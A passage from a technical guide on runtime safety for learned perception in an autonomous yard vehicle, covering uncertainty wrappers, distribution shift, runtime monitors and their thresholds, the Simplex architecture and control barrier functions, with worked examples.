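All these bounds hold only within the scope that the engineers tested, so the wrapper separately checks whether the system is still within it. The check can compare measurements with fixed limits, such as a GPS position inside the yard or a temperature above 3 °C, or calculate how similar the current data are to the development data. The next section covers detectors that look for unfamiliar images. If the check estimates a probability s of being outside the scope and the leaf gives a bound of u, a cautious engineer can assume that every output outside the scope is wrong, which gives a combined bound of s + (1 − s)u. With s = 2 percent and u = 0.37 percent,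 this is about 2.4 percent, nearly all of it from the scope check.

A poster by Kläs and Jöckel, *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, illustrates the result with a network that reads traffic signs. The wrapper gives the same output, a 50 km/h limit, uncertainty bounds of 0.2, 1.7 and 100 percent in three situations. A bound of 100 percent means the vehicle should not use the output.

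### What the wrapper's evaluations found

Gerber and colleagues tested the wrapper on pedestrian detection in a driving simulator, with weather drawn from ten years of German records and pedestrians up to 25 m away. They used about 400,000 cases each for calibration and evaluation. They were concerned that the tree's estimate can jump when the distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 m, so they also tried five methods with smoother transitions.

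The best of these, a random forest, averages many trees and had a slightly better Brier score than the plain tree, 0.119 against 0.122. But its overconfidence was 0.059, compared with less than one millionth for the plain tree. For a safety application, the plain tree's jumps seem a minor drawback next to the forest's overconfidence. The plain tree's factors, such as weather and distance, explained only about 40 percent of the variation in whether the detector was right.

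In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues extended the wrapper to sequences of images. They used photographs of German traffic signs taken from an approaching car and artificially added rain, haze, dirt on the lens and other defects. The network misclassified 7.89 percent of single images. A majority vote over all images of a sign seen up to that point reduced the error rate to 5.57 percent on average, and to 3.69 percent after ten images.

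The vote needs its own uncertainty estimate. Multiplying the uncertainties of the single images was highly overconfident, because dirt on the lens affects every image in the sequence. Taking the highest uncertainty in the sequence was safe but far too cautious. Groß and colleagues instead gave the tree extra factors, including the share of images that agree with the vote and the sum of their certainties. These two alone achieved as good a Brier score as all four factors they tried. The resulting wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence and assigned its lowest uncertainty bound, 0.72 percent, in 65.9 percent of cases.

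That bound would be a poor basis for a protective stop. As a failure probability per demand, it would only just fall within SIL 2, and a third of the cases had higher bounds. It may also be too low. The calibration set reused each of 392 image series 28 times with different defects, so the cases were not independent. The study also used only images from within the scope, so it left out the scope check.

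*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, a task conformal prediction was not designed for, and combining the two gave the best sets of answers. All these evaluations come from the institute that developed the wrapper, so an independent evaluation would be stronger evidence.

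*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) adapted the idea by using separate trees for cells that a network had assigned to the target type and cells it had not. The yard engineers could do the same for "person" and "no person" outputs, because only a wrong "no person" output can lead to a collision.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) presents a method that keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions and updates it with data from the field. Each estimate includes the share that is still unknown, which is 2/(r + 2) for two possible outcomes and r observations. For glare with rain, this share would be 10 percent after 18 observations and 0.1 percent after 1,998. If the vehicle is only 70 percent sure that it is raining, an observation counts as 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for dry weather.

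### Behaviour under distribution shift

An uncertainty estimate is most useful when conditions differ from those in training. Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods under such conditions on seven engineering data sets, which contained tables of measurements or simulations but no images. Each method had to give intervals that contain the true value 95 percent of the time.

They tested every method under three conditions. In the first, training and test data came from a random split. In the second, a mild shift, the test data overlapped with the training data but leaned towards one end, such as hotter days at a power plant. In the third, a severe shift, five data sets required extrapolation, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than 28 days from younger samples. Of the other two, one tested the methods on a new kind of engine fault and the other on an air-quality sensor's first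 winter.

The table gives the coverage of six methods, averaged over the data sets. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose intervals widen with distance from the training data.

| Method | Random split | Mild shift | Worst group under mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
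| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Conformal prediction, constant width | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Conformal prediction with a Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88, where it answered |

The first column alone gives an engineer no reason to prefer or distrust any of these methods. Under severe shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval covered between 40 and 75 percent of the true values. The Gaussian process did best partly because its intervals were so wide. On data from a ship's gas turbine, one version covered every value, but its intervals were twice as wide as the entire range of the data, too wide to give an engineer any information.

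Weighted conformal prediction returned infinite, and therefore uninformative, intervals for 85 percent of cases under severe shift and for 98 percent in the five extrapolation tests. This was correct, since the calibration data contained nothing about the new region. But the finite intervals were not always safe to rely on. On the concrete data, the method gave finite intervals for 3 percent of cases, and only 67 percent of those intervals contained the true value.

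The shift in the winter sensor example is harder to notice. Nearly all the inputs stayed within the range seen before December, but the relation between the sensor's signals and the true carbon monoxide level had changed. From December to March, the ensemble's monthly coverage was between 77 and 84 percent. Checking the inputs alone cannot detect such a change, so someone has to compare the outputs with true values.

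Improvements from tuning the methods on the original data carried over to the mild shift but had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under severe shift.

*Conformal Fusion* cites a 2019 evaluation in which ensembles consistently did better than other methods under shift. But Lawal and colleagues detected no systematic difference between methods, although seven data sets are too few to rule one out. They found that the ensemble's intervals usually grew where its errors grew, with a median correlation of 0.65, but not by enough. *Localising Dropout Variance* reports a correlation of 0.83 for an ensemble under strong shift and a weaker one for dropout sampling. It also reports that dropout sampling was more robust where the ensemble's members converged on the same answer. An ensemble's spread may therefore be a fair guide to which outputs deserve more caution, even when it should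 not be read as a probability.

Lawal and colleagues found that methods built on decision trees gave constant answers beyond the last split and covered at most 4 percent of the true values when extrapolating to buildings with more glass. They did not test the uncertainty wrapper, but the finding applies to it. The yard wrapper's leaf "no glare, beyond 10 m" gives the same bound at 11 m and at 60 m, so the scope check has to exclude distances that the calibration cases did not include.

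### Turning an estimate into a decision

*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) evaluates an uncertainty estimate by its effect on the planner and controller that use it. If the interval for a person's distance is 2 m too wide, the error does not matter when the person is walking away from the lane, but it can cause a needless stop when they are standing in the lane.

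The simplest use of the interval is to widen the safety margin. For the person in the rain cape, the control software can plan with the near end of the interval, 6.4 m, instead of the estimate of 12 m. If the vehicle needs 0.9 s to react to the network's output and brakes at 2 m/s², the formula from the previous section gives a maximum speed of about 3.6 m/s. The vehicle should therefore slow down slightly from the full 4 m/s that the estimate alone would have allowed.

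The engineers need a threshold for "no person" outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which covers language-model agents, recommends intervening when the expected value of doing so exceeds its cost, whatever the uncertainty score. In the yard, the decision to intervene also depends on how often people are in the lane. If one image in 100 contains a person and there are no false alarms, the wrapper's bound of 7.5 percent for glare means that up to about one in 1,300 "no person" outputs is wrong. Without glare and within 10 m, the figure is about one in 27,000.

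Suppose the scanner guarantees the stop, so if the network misses a person, the result is a hard stop and perhaps a falling crate. If the engineers judge this to be 2,000 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, the vehicle should slow down in the glare and keep its speed otherwise. They could not use the same reasoning for the lorry drivers on the dock if the network alone protected them. The estimate would then be part of the safety function, and the engineers would have to set the threshold from the required failure rate.

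Jumps in the wrapper's uncertainty estimate can make the vehicle brake and accelerate repeatedly as a measurement moves back and forth across a boundary. The control software can avoid this by slowing the vehicle at once but speeding it up only after several seconds of low uncertainty.

When the scope check fails or the interval is infinite, the vehicle needs a fallback. Lawal and colleagues list a conservative default, an engineering margin, human review and another measurement. For the yard vehicle, these could mean slowing to 1 m/s, lengthening the protective field, calling the remote operator, or waiting for the glare to pass. They also recommend reporting how often a method declines to answer, because each refusal passes the decision to something or someone else. If the yard vehicle declined on 85 percent of its winter images, it would spend most of the season crawling or waiting for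 the operator, and staff would soon ask to be able to switch off the check.

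## Detecting inputs and outputs that should not be trusted

The yard vehicle's control software must either use or ignore an output of the network, however well the vehicle estimates its uncertainty. A monitor makes this decision during operation. Most monitors calculate a score, such as how unusual an image looks, and reject the output when the score crosses a threshold.

No score can directly measure whether an output is right while the vehicle is driving, because the correct answer is not available. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, identifies this as the limitation of monitoring during operation. Monitors therefore check for indirect signs of error. European aviation guidance, as summarised in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), distinguishes between monitoring the input, the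 output and the network's internal representation of the situation.

### Monitoring the input

The simplest input monitor checks whether the system is inside its operating domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits, such as a distance of at most 3 nautical miles and a roll angle of at most 10 degrees. Engineers can verify such rules the way they verify conventional software. But the monitor had no weather data, so it would have accepted a foggy image taken within those limits.

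Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues calculated four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). They fitted a curve to the distribution of each property and set limits that cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1 percent. In operation, their monitor rejects an image if any of the four properties is outside its limits.

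In the yard, such a monitor could detect low sun or a dirty lens. It would probably miss a crouching worker on an overcast morning, because the worker fills too few pixels to change any of the four properties much. To detect unfamiliar content, engineers usually need a second learned component, such as a network trained to compress and reconstruct familiar images. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image contains something new.

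Dario and colleagues tested their image-statistics monitor on 2,212 landing images to which they had added fog, blur, noise or brightness at three strengths. In the strongest fog, it caught 96 percent of the network's errors, but only because it rejected 95 percent of all images. The network was right on 71 percent of them. With medium-strength frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39 percent of the images, and the monitor caught only about one in six of these errors.

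Engineers can measure how often a detector rejects familiar images, but they have no representative sample of unfamiliar ones. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) concludes that engineers cannot justify an absolute detection rate for such a detector. Simple checks are easier to quantify. For example, a system may be intended for use only in Germany, with half of its out-of-scope use occurring because the car has left the country. If a check detects this in 99 percent of cases, it detects at least 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5 percent of all out-of-scope use. Engineers would still need evidence for the estimate of one half.

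### Monitoring the internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a network's units produce while it processes an input. A method called Outside-the-Box records them for the training data and groups similar cases. For each group, it stores the lowest and highest value of every unit, and these ranges form a box. Suppose the first unit in one group ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 and the second from 1.1 to 3.0. If a new input produces values of 0.5 and 3.4, it lies outside this box, so the method rejects the network's output unless the values fit another group's box.

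A few outliers can make a box much larger. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore left out the training images that the network got wrong. Over 54 test scenarios, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent. About 68 percent of rejections were justified with or without these images.

The method misses any error whose activations resemble those of a correct output. Disturbed images can cause many such errors, because the disturbance also affects the activations that the monitor checks. With the strongest noise in the landing images, the network was wrong 82 percent of the time, and the box monitor of Dario and colleagues caught only 6 percent of these errors. The monitor also cannot flag a runway that the network misses entirely, because it examines only the activations behind each detection.

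*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) trains a monitor to detect when a person detector has missed someone. The monitor compares the detector's activations with the representation that DINO, a general-purpose image model, produces for the same image. In training, it learns to turn each into a short vector of numbers, so that the two vectors point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone and in different directions when it has missed someone. In operation, the monitor rejects the detector's output if the angle between the vectors is large.

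The monitor's threshold was set to reject 5 percent of the images in which the detector had found everyone. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3 percent of people without the monitor and 84.5 percent in the images that the monitor accepted. The detector still missed nearly one in six people in the accepted images, so the monitor would be useful as a warning signal, but its acceptance of an image would not be a sufficient reason to keep driving.

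Another approach is to identify the internal features that correct outputs depend on and discard any output produced without them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes this for images that look normal and produce a confident answer but do not activate those features. Engineers would still have to check that the features are sensible. If the yard network relies on yellow vests, a monitor that requires the vest feature would accept outputs based on that mistake.

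### Monitoring the output

Conventional software can check whether an output is physically plausible. Given the camera's height and angle, it can calculate how tall a person should appear at each point in the image and reject a detected "person" who would have to be 4 m tall. It can also compare successive images, because people do not normally appear in the middle of an empty lane or vanish from it within a tenth of a second.

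These checks catch false detections and outputs that flicker. They miss a worker whom the network overlooks in every image, because an empty lane is plausible and consistent from image to image. A person who appears suddenly can also be real, such as someone stepping out from behind a trailer. The vehicle should slow down when a detection is doubtful, rather than discard the detection and drive on.

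Some monitors predict the next measurement and raise an alarm when the prediction error is too large. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested such monitors on simulated moving robots with gradually increasing disturbances. The monitors did not detect disturbances that swung evenly around zero. Some fragile robots failed before any internal monitor could respond, so the paper recommends adding external monitoring.

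A second sensor can reveal errors that look consistent in the camera images. Suppose the yard scanner can measure distances beyond its protective field. If it reports an object 9 m ahead and the network reports an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong, and the software can slow the vehicle without determining which one. The comparison does not reveal the error if the network labels a crouching worker as a pallet, because the scanner cannot tell the two apart. If the network fails to detect a lorry driver on the dock edge, the scanner does not detect him either.

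The second channel can be one of the conventional guards described earlier. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), for example, pairs learned perception with a verifiable safety layer so that the system can tolerate the learned component's errors during operation.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

It is tempting to treat an unfamiliar input as a wrong output waiting to happen. Guérin and colleagues argue that these are different things, and that a monitor should reject the network's errors whether or not the input is familiar. They call an input "out of model scope" if this particular network gets it wrong. The yard offers examples of all four combinations:

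| Input | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A standing worker in daylight | A crouching worker, although the training images include some |
| Unfamiliar | A worker in the first snow of the year | A worker in a hooded rain cape |

A perfect out-of-distribution detector would stop the vehicle for the worker in the snow but let it drive on towards the crouching worker.

The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also unclear. One network that Guérin and colleagues tested classified 93.7 percent of small pictures of animals and vehicles correctly. Doubling the brightness reduced its accuracy to 80.4 percent, and quadrupling it reduced accuracy to 37.9 percent. A monitor that rejected every picture with doubled brightness would discard about four correct answers for each error it prevented.

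In their main experiment, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three sets of ordinary images with nine sets of unusual ones. Some unusual images showed objects that the network had no label for, some had altered brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and some were adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately modified to cause an error. With two networks, this gave 54 scenarios. The researchers knew which images were unusual, so they could simulate a detector that rejects all the unusual images and nothing else.

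Even this perfect detector missed some of the network's errors. It did best on unknown objects, where the network can never be right, but in more than half of those scenarios it still missed over 7 percent of the errors, and all the errors it missed there were on ordinary images. In the scenarios with altered and adversarial images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct outputs. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether Guérin and colleagues scored them on finding unusual images or finding errors. A good result in out-of-distribution detection is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will make a system safe.

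Engineers still have a reason to reject unfamiliar inputs, because the error rates they measured hold only for the conditions they tested. The uncertainty wrapper's scope check is there for the same reason. Engineers need a different monitor to find errors within the tested conditions.

### Safety gained, hazard left, availability lost

In the same year, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for monitors:

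- Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes.
- Residual hazard is the hazard that remains with the monitor in place.
- Availability cost is the useful work that the system loses because of the monitor.

In the simplest version, engineers treat all wrong outputs as equally dangerous and all unnecessary rejections as equally undesirable. They then count the errors the monitor catches, the errors it misses and the correct outputs it rejects, and divide each count by the number of cases.

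Suppose the yard vehicle has 100,000 encounters in which the network must judge what is ahead, and the network errs 200 times. A monitor catches 170 of these errors and also rejects 2 percent of the 99,800 correct outputs, or 1,996. The safety gain is 170/100,000 = 0.0017, the residual hazard is 30/100,000 = 0.0003, and the availability cost is 1,996/100,000, or about 0.02.

The monitor reduces the number of errors from 200 to 30, but it interrupts 2,166 encounters (170 + 1,996), and only about 8 percent of these interruptions are justified. At 100 encounters per shift, staff would see about two interruptions per shift, but a justified one only about every six shifts. The monitor also fails on 15 percent of the errors, whereas even a SIL 1 function may fail on fewer than 10 percent of its demands.

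Few alarms are real because errors are rare, and the share of real alarms falls further if the network improves. If the developers halve the network's errors to 100 and the monitor works as well as before, it catches 85 errors and rejects 1,998 correct outputs, so 4 percent of alarms are real. The 68 percent for the box monitor came from test sets full of unusual images, so it does not indicate how often an alarm in the yard would be justified.

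Judging a monitor by individual outputs can also give a misleading picture of the whole system. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian steps out in front of a car. Their monitor checked the image contrast and the consistency of detections, and stopped the car when either looked wrong. In the image-by-image count, it caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and unnecessarily rejected 6.5 percent of images. However, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80 percent.

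The difference arises mainly because each run lasted 220 images and a single alarm ended the drive. A real vehicle could start again after a false alarm, so 80 percent is a pessimistic figure. Only eight runs, about 15 percent, would have ended in an accident without the monitor, so "half" is a rough estimate.

False alarms can even be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor that rejects unsafe landing sites for a drone in an emergency. The monitor removed about 80 percent of the hazard when evaluated site by site, but only about a third when evaluated by where the drone finally landed. If the monitor rejects a good site and no other is available, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) accordingly stresses evaluating monitors in the complete system, for example by running the same simulated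 scenarios with and without the monitor.

### Moving the threshold

Engineers can set the yard monitor to reject more or fewer outputs. The table shows four settings of the monitor. The 2 percent row is the example above. The other rows are calculated by assuming that the scores of correct and wrong outputs follow two normal curves of equal width.

| Correct outputs rejected | False alarms | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Share of alarms that are real |
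|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 499 | 139 | 61 | 22% |
| 2% | 1,996 | 170 | 30 | 8% |
| 10% | 9,980 | 193 | 7 | 2% |

Catching more errors produces an increasing number of false alarms per additional error. Moving from 0.5 to 2 percent catches 31 more errors, with 48 false alarms for each. Moving from 2 to 10 percent catches another 23, with 347 false alarms for each.

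The best setting depends on what the vehicle does when an alarm is raised. If it only slows down, the 10 percent row is the best of the four, because the engineers in the previous section judged a missed person to be 2,000 times as bad as an unnecessary slowdown. If every alarm caused a hard stop, and a missed person were only 100 times as bad as an unnecessary one, the 2 percent row would be better.

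The percentages in the table refer to encounters. If the monitor instead rejected 2 percent of correct outputs for individual images, then at ten images a second it would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average. The software could wait until the monitor rejects several outputs in a row, but the vehicle travels 0.4 m during each additional image.

### What recent tests imply for the threshold

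The table assumes a fairly good monitor. Results on realistic tasks are often much worse. In the runway experiment of Dario and colleagues, the network was wrong on about 20 percent of the landing images, even without artificial fog or noise. Dividing their results by the numbers of wrong and correct outputs gives these rates:

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
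| Operating domain | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% |
| Activation boxes | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same percentage in both columns. The two input monitors come close to this, while the activation monitor is clearly better than chance. The test was strict, since a detection counted as correct only if it overlapped the runway's true position by at least 70 percent. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use.

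A threshold that works on ordinary images may not suit unusual ones. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the threshold from their ordinary photographs to six other kinds of image. In accepted images with rain, snow or fog, the detector found 71.4 percent of the people, compared with 84.5 percent in the ordinary photographs. In sketches it found only 29.5 percent, compared with 34.1 percent when using a simpler monitor that flags unusual activations. Averaged over all six kinds, the new monitor's lead over the best simple one was only 1.4 percentage points. It was still about 3 points ahead on the weather images, which matter most for the yard.

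*TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether statistics of a network's behaviour stay within their normal ranges. With a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, it flagged 13.6 percent of images from an unrelated data set and missed most adversarial inputs. Such a weak signal can still be useful over a long series of images. The monitor would raise an average of about seven alarms in 50 unfamiliar images, compared with 0.5 in 50 normal ones. This could reveal that a lens has become dirty during a shift. But 50 images take five seconds, in which the vehicle travels 20 m, so this method would be too slow to protect a person already in the lane.

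Tests on robot arms show a similar problem. Researchers can use conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold, but its guarantee no longer holds after a distribution shift. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that even without such a shift, the guarantee applies only to successful runs. It therefore limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor will catch failures.

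The effect of the threshold also depends on the monitored network. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), one robot controller gave similar results with several ways of setting the threshold, but with another controller, constant thresholds did noticeably worse than one that varied during a task. Engineers who replace the yard network therefore cannot simply keep the old monitor's threshold.

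A small error in the threshold can determine whether a monitor raises an alarm. In an example from *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a robot's gripper fingers had worn down in a way that did not show up on its camera. The monitor's score peaked at 0.71, just below the threshold of 0.73, so it never raised an alarm. A threshold of 0.70 would have caught the failure, but nobody could have known that beforehand. A version of the monitor that kept learning after deployment raised an alarm after 3.5 seconds. The researchers selected this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often such near misses occur.

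Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, compared ways of choosing a threshold for 24 monitors and nine kinds of unusual input. The best thresholds came from combining ordinary images with examples of the same kind of unusual input used in the final test. Without those examples, ordinary images alone generally worked as well as, or better than, ordinary images combined with a broad mixture of other unusual inputs. Published tests may therefore overstate a monitor's performance if researchers tuned it on the same kind of unusual input they used to evaluate it.

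The formula for choosing the threshold also matters. The F1 score, a common choice, combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are real. In 116 of 864 cases, it selected a threshold that rejected every output. Dang and colleagues obtained more balanced results with the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted. In the yard table, this formula would select the 10 percent row whether an alarm causes a slowdown or a hard stop, so engineers should instead use their own estimates of the consequences of missed errors and false alarms.

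The engineers already know about glare and rain capes in the yard, so they should include images of both when they set the threshold. They should then keep the threshold fixed and test it on new images, reporting results separately for each condition. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends measuring false alarms, misses and usable lead time on runs not used to set the threshold. Lead time matters because the vehicle needs at least 6 m to stop, so an alarm raised when a person is 5 m ahead comes too late.

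If the monitor misses too many people in rain capes, the engineers can make it stricter, but the vehicle may then respond to false alarms for much of November. A lower speed limit on rainy days might cause less delay, and it would work even when the monitor fails to raise an alarm.

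## Limiting or replacing the learned component's commands

Conventional software can enforce a lower speed limit on rainy days, whatever the network outputs. Engineers can also design the system to hand control to a simpler controller, make the smallest necessary correction to each command, block commands that break a rule, or run several networks and compare their outputs. Most of these designs depend on measuring how close the vehicle is to danger, and they fail if that measurement comes from the network that made the mistake.

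### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new controllers on a running system without endangering it. It has three parts:

- The high-performance controller is capable but unverified, and normally has control.
- The safe controller does less but is simple enough to verify.
- The safety monitor switches between the two.

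The yard vehicle has a basic version of this. The network and the driving software are the high-performance controller, the stop circuit is the safe controller, and the scanner's protective field is the monitor.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent harm. At 4 m/s, the vehicle needs 6 m to stop, so if it is 5 m from a pallet, no controller can prevent the collision, even though the vehicle has not hit anything yet. Engineers therefore have to set the switching boundary around the states from which the safe controller can still avoid harm, which is a smaller set than the states in which no harm has occurred.

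The monitor must also allow for the time until its next check. Suppose it checks the distance every 0.1 s and finds the vehicle 6.2 m from the pallet. The vehicle could still stop in time, but at the next check it will be 5.8 m away, too close to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at 6.2 m, based on the predicted state rather than the current one.

The boundary is harder to find for a system that cannot simply stop. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) worked it out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* for a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm. The controller moves the arm to keep the pole upright. The state x consists of the angles and angular speeds of the arm and pole. The region of attraction is the set of states from which a controller can bring the system back to its target.

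The exact shape of this region has no formula for a nonlinear system, so Nesti and colleagues fitted an ellipsoid inside it:

xᵀPx < 1.

An optimisation program computed the matrix P to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The expression on the left is 0 when the pole is upright and at rest, and reaches 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid, where the monitor switches control to the safe controller. The monitor returns control to the network only when the value falls below 0.1, because the two controllers might otherwise alternate rapidly at the edge.

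The high-performance controller was a small neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation. After a strong push, the network drove the pole towards a fall. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which steadied the pole, and the network then took over again. The monitor ran every 2 ms and also checked whether the network had delivered a fresh command, since a late command can be as harmful as a wrong one. The check was useful because the round trip through the network took 0.3 to 3.98 ms of a 4 ms control cycle.

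The network and the safety software ran on the same chip but in separate virtual machines, so a crash or a cyberattack on the network's side would not disable the monitor. The researchers left out the one-step prediction to save computing time, relying instead on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true region. They had no failures in their experiments, but they recommend including the prediction in other designs.

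### How far ahead the monitor must look

The prediction is only as accurate as the model behind it. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested this on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They calculated in advance the positions and headings from which a conventional path-following controller could bring it back. They then injected faults into the main controller, for example by reversing its steering commands, and relied on the monitor to switch to the conventional controller in time.

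With a look-ahead of one control cycle (0.05 s), the robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs of a simulation that used the same equations as the calculation, although its largest deviation was 0.98 m. The table shows the results for the physical robot driving in circles, combined across nine test configurations for each look-ahead time.

| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
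|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond, so the proof, though correct for the equations, did not hold for the robot. A look-ahead of 0.75 s worked in every configuration, but it was found by trial and error, so the proof does not show whether it would be enough on wet leaves.

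In a final test, a network trained on recordings of human driving steered the robot along an urban track. With a look-ahead of 0.6 s, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path in all three runs. The safe controllers took over about once per run, for roughly a second. Jäger and colleagues did not count brief activations at the start and end.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement in its F-16 fighters since 2014. The unverified controller here is the pilot, who may lose consciousness in a hard turn or overlook the ground while concentrating on a target. A computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and climbed at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the computer flies this escape manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

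The developers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. An early takeover would interfere with low-level flying, and pilots would probably switch the system off. The computer can wait until almost the last moment to take over because engineers know the aircraft's dynamics and the escape manoeuvre very well.

The argument would change little if a neural network flew the aircraft, because the system does not depend on how the pilot chose the course. The system needs the map and the aircraft's position, so a mast missing from the map would not trigger the manoeuvre.

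### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor takes control away from the network altogether. A safety filter leaves the network in control and changes a command only as far as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h(x) of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

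where γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The safety margin h may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. Far from the boundary, the vehicle can approach quickly. At the boundary, h may not shrink at all, so a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there.

If the network proposes the command u_net, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to it:

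minimise (u − u_net)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh.

If u_net already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. In many machines the command affects the state linearly, so that ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The condition then becomes

∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh,

which is linear in u. A computer can solve such a problem quickly and reliably.

Jäger and colleagues point out that the optimisation is much harder for other machines, and that engineers can hardly guarantee it will finish within the control cycle. It may also have no solution, for instance if two constraints conflict or the brakes are too weak. Finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited actuators remains an open problem.

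### The barrier and speed limit for the yard vehicle

The yard vehicle is simple enough to work through by hand. Let d be the distance to the nearest object, as measured by the scanner, and v the speed. With a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 0.5v + v²/4. The barrier function is the distance left over:

h = d − 0.5v − v²/4.

If the object stands still, d decreases at the rate v. An acceleration u changes the speed, so

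dh/dt = −v − (0.5 + 0.5v)u.

Inserting this into the barrier condition and solving for u gives the largest permitted acceleration:

u ≤ (γh − v)/(0.5 + 0.5v).

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 3 m/s and is 5 m from a pallet. Then h = 5 − 1.5 − 2.25 = 1.25 m. If the driving software asks for an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the result depends on γ:

| γ (per second) | Largest permitted acceleration | What the filter does |
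|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.875 m/s² | Brakes at 0.875 m/s² |
| 2 | −0.25 m/s² | Brakes at 0.25 m/s² |
| 4 | +1 m/s² | Passes the command on unchanged |

A small γ makes the vehicle brake early and gently, and a large one lets it keep its speed longer and brake harder later. On the boundary, where h = 0, the filter requires a deceleration of 2v/(1 + v). This is less than 2 m/s² at any speed, so the brakes can provide it.

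The condition assumes that each command takes effect at once, but the real brakes may need half a second. A filter that commanded only 1.6 m/s² of braking on the boundary at 4 m/s would stop the vehicle too late, so the scanner's stop circuit, which applies full braking at that point, has to stay. The filter is meant to make such stops rare.

The same barrier gives a speed limit when the view is short. Suppose heavy rain reduces the scanner's reliable range to 5 m. Even if the scanner reports nothing, an object could be standing just beyond that range, so the vehicle must be able to stop within 5 m:

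0.5v + v²/4 ≤ 5, or v² + 2v − 20 ≤ 0.

The highest permitted speed is √21 − 1, or about 3.58 m/s. If the range can be wrong by 0.5 m, the engineers have to plan for 4.5 m, which lowers the limit to √19 − 1, or about 3.36 m/s. If the object could be a person walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 m/s, the limit drops to 2.25 m/s without the range error and 2.04 m/s with it.

The limit applies whatever the network outputs. A wrong command can still make the vehicle drive slowly, stop for no reason or take a poor route, but it can't make it drive too fast for what the scanner can detect.

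### Speed zones on a rover

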